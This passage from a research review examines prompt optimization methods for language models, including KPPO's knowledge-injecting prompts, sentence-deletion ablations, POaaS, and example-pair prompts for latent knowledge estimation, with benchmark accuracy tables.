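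### Writing facts into the prompt

Xu, Zhang and Liu (2025), in *Beyond Elicitation*, assume that rewording a prompt cannot bring out a fact the model never learned. Their optimizer, KPPO, therefore adds the missing facts to the prompt. DeepSeek-V3 rewrites the prompts for a far smaller answering model, either Llama 3.1-8B or Qwen 2.5-7B.

In each of 60 rounds, the small model answers five training questions. DeepSeek-V3 explains the errors, names the knowledge that the prompt lacks, and writes several new prompts, each an outline of topics with facts listed under them. KPPO then compares every new prompt $p'$ with the old prompt $p$ on the ten most recent training questions, $Q$:

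$$\Delta S = \sum_{(x,y) \in Q} \left[ f(p', x, y) - f(p, x, y) \right], \qquad D = \sum_{(x,y) \in Q} \mathbb{1}\left[ f(p', x, y) \ne f(p, x, y) \right],$$

where $f$ is 1 if the model answers question $x$ correctly and 0 if not. A new prompt must have a positive $\Delta S$ to stay in the running. Among prompts with the same $\Delta S$, KPPO prefers the one with the smaller $D$. For example, a prompt that fixes two answers and breaks none has $\Delta S = 2$ and $D = 2$. It beats a prompt that fixes four and breaks two, for which $\Delta S$ is also 2 but $D$ is 6. At the end, accuracy on a validation set decides between the remaining prompts.

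Xu and colleagues tested KPPO on 15 tasks: one on financial sentiment, one on legal rulings and 13 on medicine. The average accuracies (%) were:

| Method | Llama 3.1-8B | Qwen 2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| "You are a helpful assistant" | 60.1 | 57.5 |
| Best optimizer that only rewords | 61.5 | 58.9 |
| Most similar solved training questions | 58.5 | 53.0 |
| Web search to check and edit the answer | 62.6 | 60.1 |
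| KPPO | 67.6 | 64.9 |

KPPO beats the best rewording method by about six points on both models. The largest improvement for Llama was on questions about medical codes, from 28.3% to 51.7%, but KPPO still leads by about five points on Llama without that task.

One of these questions concerns the procedure code 03190Z. The prompt from PromptAgent, one of the rewording optimizers, gives general advice to "analyze prefixes, suffixes, and their implications", and the model gets the question wrong. KPPO's prompt contains the rule that the ending "0Z" means "No Device", and the model gets it right. This rule applies to every code with that ending, so a prompt can supply real knowledge about test questions that the search never used, whereas AutoPrompt's prompts had mostly supplied a preference for common answers.

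This also suggests why specialist rules helped here but not on Humanity's Last Exam. Medical codes share conventions, so a rule learned from one error can settle other questions, whereas the exam's very hard questions come from unrelated fields and have little in common. Xu and colleagues increased the overlap by choosing training questions that resemble the test questions. Just showing the model the most similar training questions lowered the average, so resemblance alone wasn't enough. On the medical codes, however, the same method raised Llama's accuracy to 46.7%, which is most of what KPPO achieved.

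A search can also keep false statements if they happen to push the model towards the right options. Xu and colleagues checked the added statements with Gemini 3 Pro and human reviewers and found 92.5% of them accurate. When they instead selected prompts during the search by accuracy on the whole validation set, only 83.4% of the statements were accurate.

### Deleting one sentence at a time

Researchers can sort the sentences added to a readable prompt by whether they specify the answer's format, clarify the question or state a fact. They can then delete a sentence and measure the score again. AutoPrompt's tokens can be hard to sort this way, and OptiPrompt's vectors can be even harder.

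Xu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3 had written an average of 56.8 points of domain knowledge into each of the prompts they examined for Llama, about 26 times as many as OPRO, the best rewording optimizer for that model. They also ran a version of KPPO that prunes its prompts during the search. Pruning removed 30–50% of the knowledge points and lowered Llama's accuracy by 2.9 points, out of the 7.5 it had gained over the minimal prompt. This only roughly tests the effect of deleting knowledge, because pruning during the search leads to a different prompt rather than the same one with sentences missing.

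*From Monolithic to Modular* (2026) reports a cleaner experiment, which removed whole segments of a finished prompt or reset them to their original wording. On SQuADv2, a reading-comprehension test, restoring the original task description lowered the score by 0.064, and removing the response format lowered it by 0.028. The original background information did just as well as the optimized version, and removing the role assigned to the model raised the score by 0.021. On another benchmark, TEval, removing the response format caused the largest drop, 0.084.

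In *POaaS*, Shim, Kim and colleagues (2026) edit each question individually, using one small model to correct typos, another to improve the phrasing and a third to supply up to three background facts. A filter is meant to reject additions that give away the answer. The system raised a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's average score on tests of factual accuracy from 44.5% to 48.1%, while three optimizers that rewrite instructions lowered it. These averages reflect all three editing models together, so they don't show how much the added facts contributed. Switching off only the fact-adding model would test that.

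A drop in performance after deleting a sentence shows that the sentence mattered, but not whether the model had already learned the fact. The rule about "0Z" might have given Llama new information or led it to apply a convention it had already learned. One test is to ask Llama what the ending means without giving it the prompt. If it answers correctly across several wordings of the question, the rule probably led it to apply something it had already learned. Deleting a sentence can also understate its importance if another sentence in the prompt contains the same information.

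### Example pairs instead of a template

Wu, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable Latent Knowledge Estimation in LLMs*, dropped the worded question altogether. They gave a model a list of subjects and objects that share a relation, followed by the subject of the test fact:

$$\sigma(x, r) = x_1\, y_1\, x_2\, y_2 \dots x_n\, y_n\, x.$$

A prompt can consist of subject-answer pairs followed by a new subject. After "Feynman 1918 Heisenberg 1901 Einstein", the model should continue with 1879. It has to infer both the relation, here year of birth, and the form of the answer from the pairs. Wu and colleagues used 50 random pairs per relation rather than searching for the best prompt.

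They compared this method with handwritten templates and with templates that Jiang and colleagues had mined from Wikipedia, on 12 relations and four open models. In one test, the model continued the text freely. In the other, they compared the probabilities of 100 possible answers, all from the same relation. The accuracies (%) were:

| Prompt | Free continuation | 100 options |
|---|---|---|
| 50 example pairs | 61 | 78 |
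| Handwritten templates | 45 | 71 |
| Mined templates | 32 | 50 |

The advantage over handwritten templates shrinks from 16 points to 7 when the model only has to rank given options, so more than half of it seems to come from showing the model what an answer looks like. The low scores for mined templates are weak evidence about prompt search because Wu and colleagues drew three mined templates per relation at random instead of taking the best ones. Their sample includes phrases such as "x and liberal" for the relation that states what kind of thing x is.

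The template prompts also contained no examples. For one relation, the original broadcaster of a programme, Wu and colleagues put the templates' words between the subject and object of each example pair. Plain spaces worked as well as those words, or better for some models. So the improvement comes more from the examples than from leaving out the template.

To find out what the examples contribute, Wu and colleagues gave Mistral-7B a list of 200 Nobel laureates and their birth years. Replacing 40 of the pairs with invented people and years barely changed the probabilities of the correct years for the remaining laureates. Replacing 40 real birth years with wrong ones lowered those probabilities sharply. An invented person still fits the pattern of a name followed by a birth year, but a wrong year for a known laureate suggests that the list is about something else. For birth years, the examples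 thus seem mainly to convey the question. They don't provide anyone else's birth year, although they show the likely range.

Wu and colleagues argue that a prompt with no words besides the example pairs avoids hidden hints. But the model can also pick up from the examples which answers are common, much as a prompt search can from its training facts. Accuracy on the position a sports player holds rose from 17% with handwritten templates to 43% with pairs, one of the largest improvements. Always giving the most common answer scores 41.7% on the same relation in LAMA. The two test sets differ, so the similar scores may be a coincidence. Asking about invented players after the same 50 pairs would show how strongly the examples bias the model towards one position.

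Too few example pairs can also leave the question unclear. Wu and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B only Einstein's name and birth year, followed by the name Peter Grünberg. The model continued with 2007, the year Grünberg won the Nobel Prize, instead of 1939, the year he was born, apparently recalling a true fact for the wrong relation. It gave the right year after four laureates with their correct birth years, or after only two when the text included the words "was born in".
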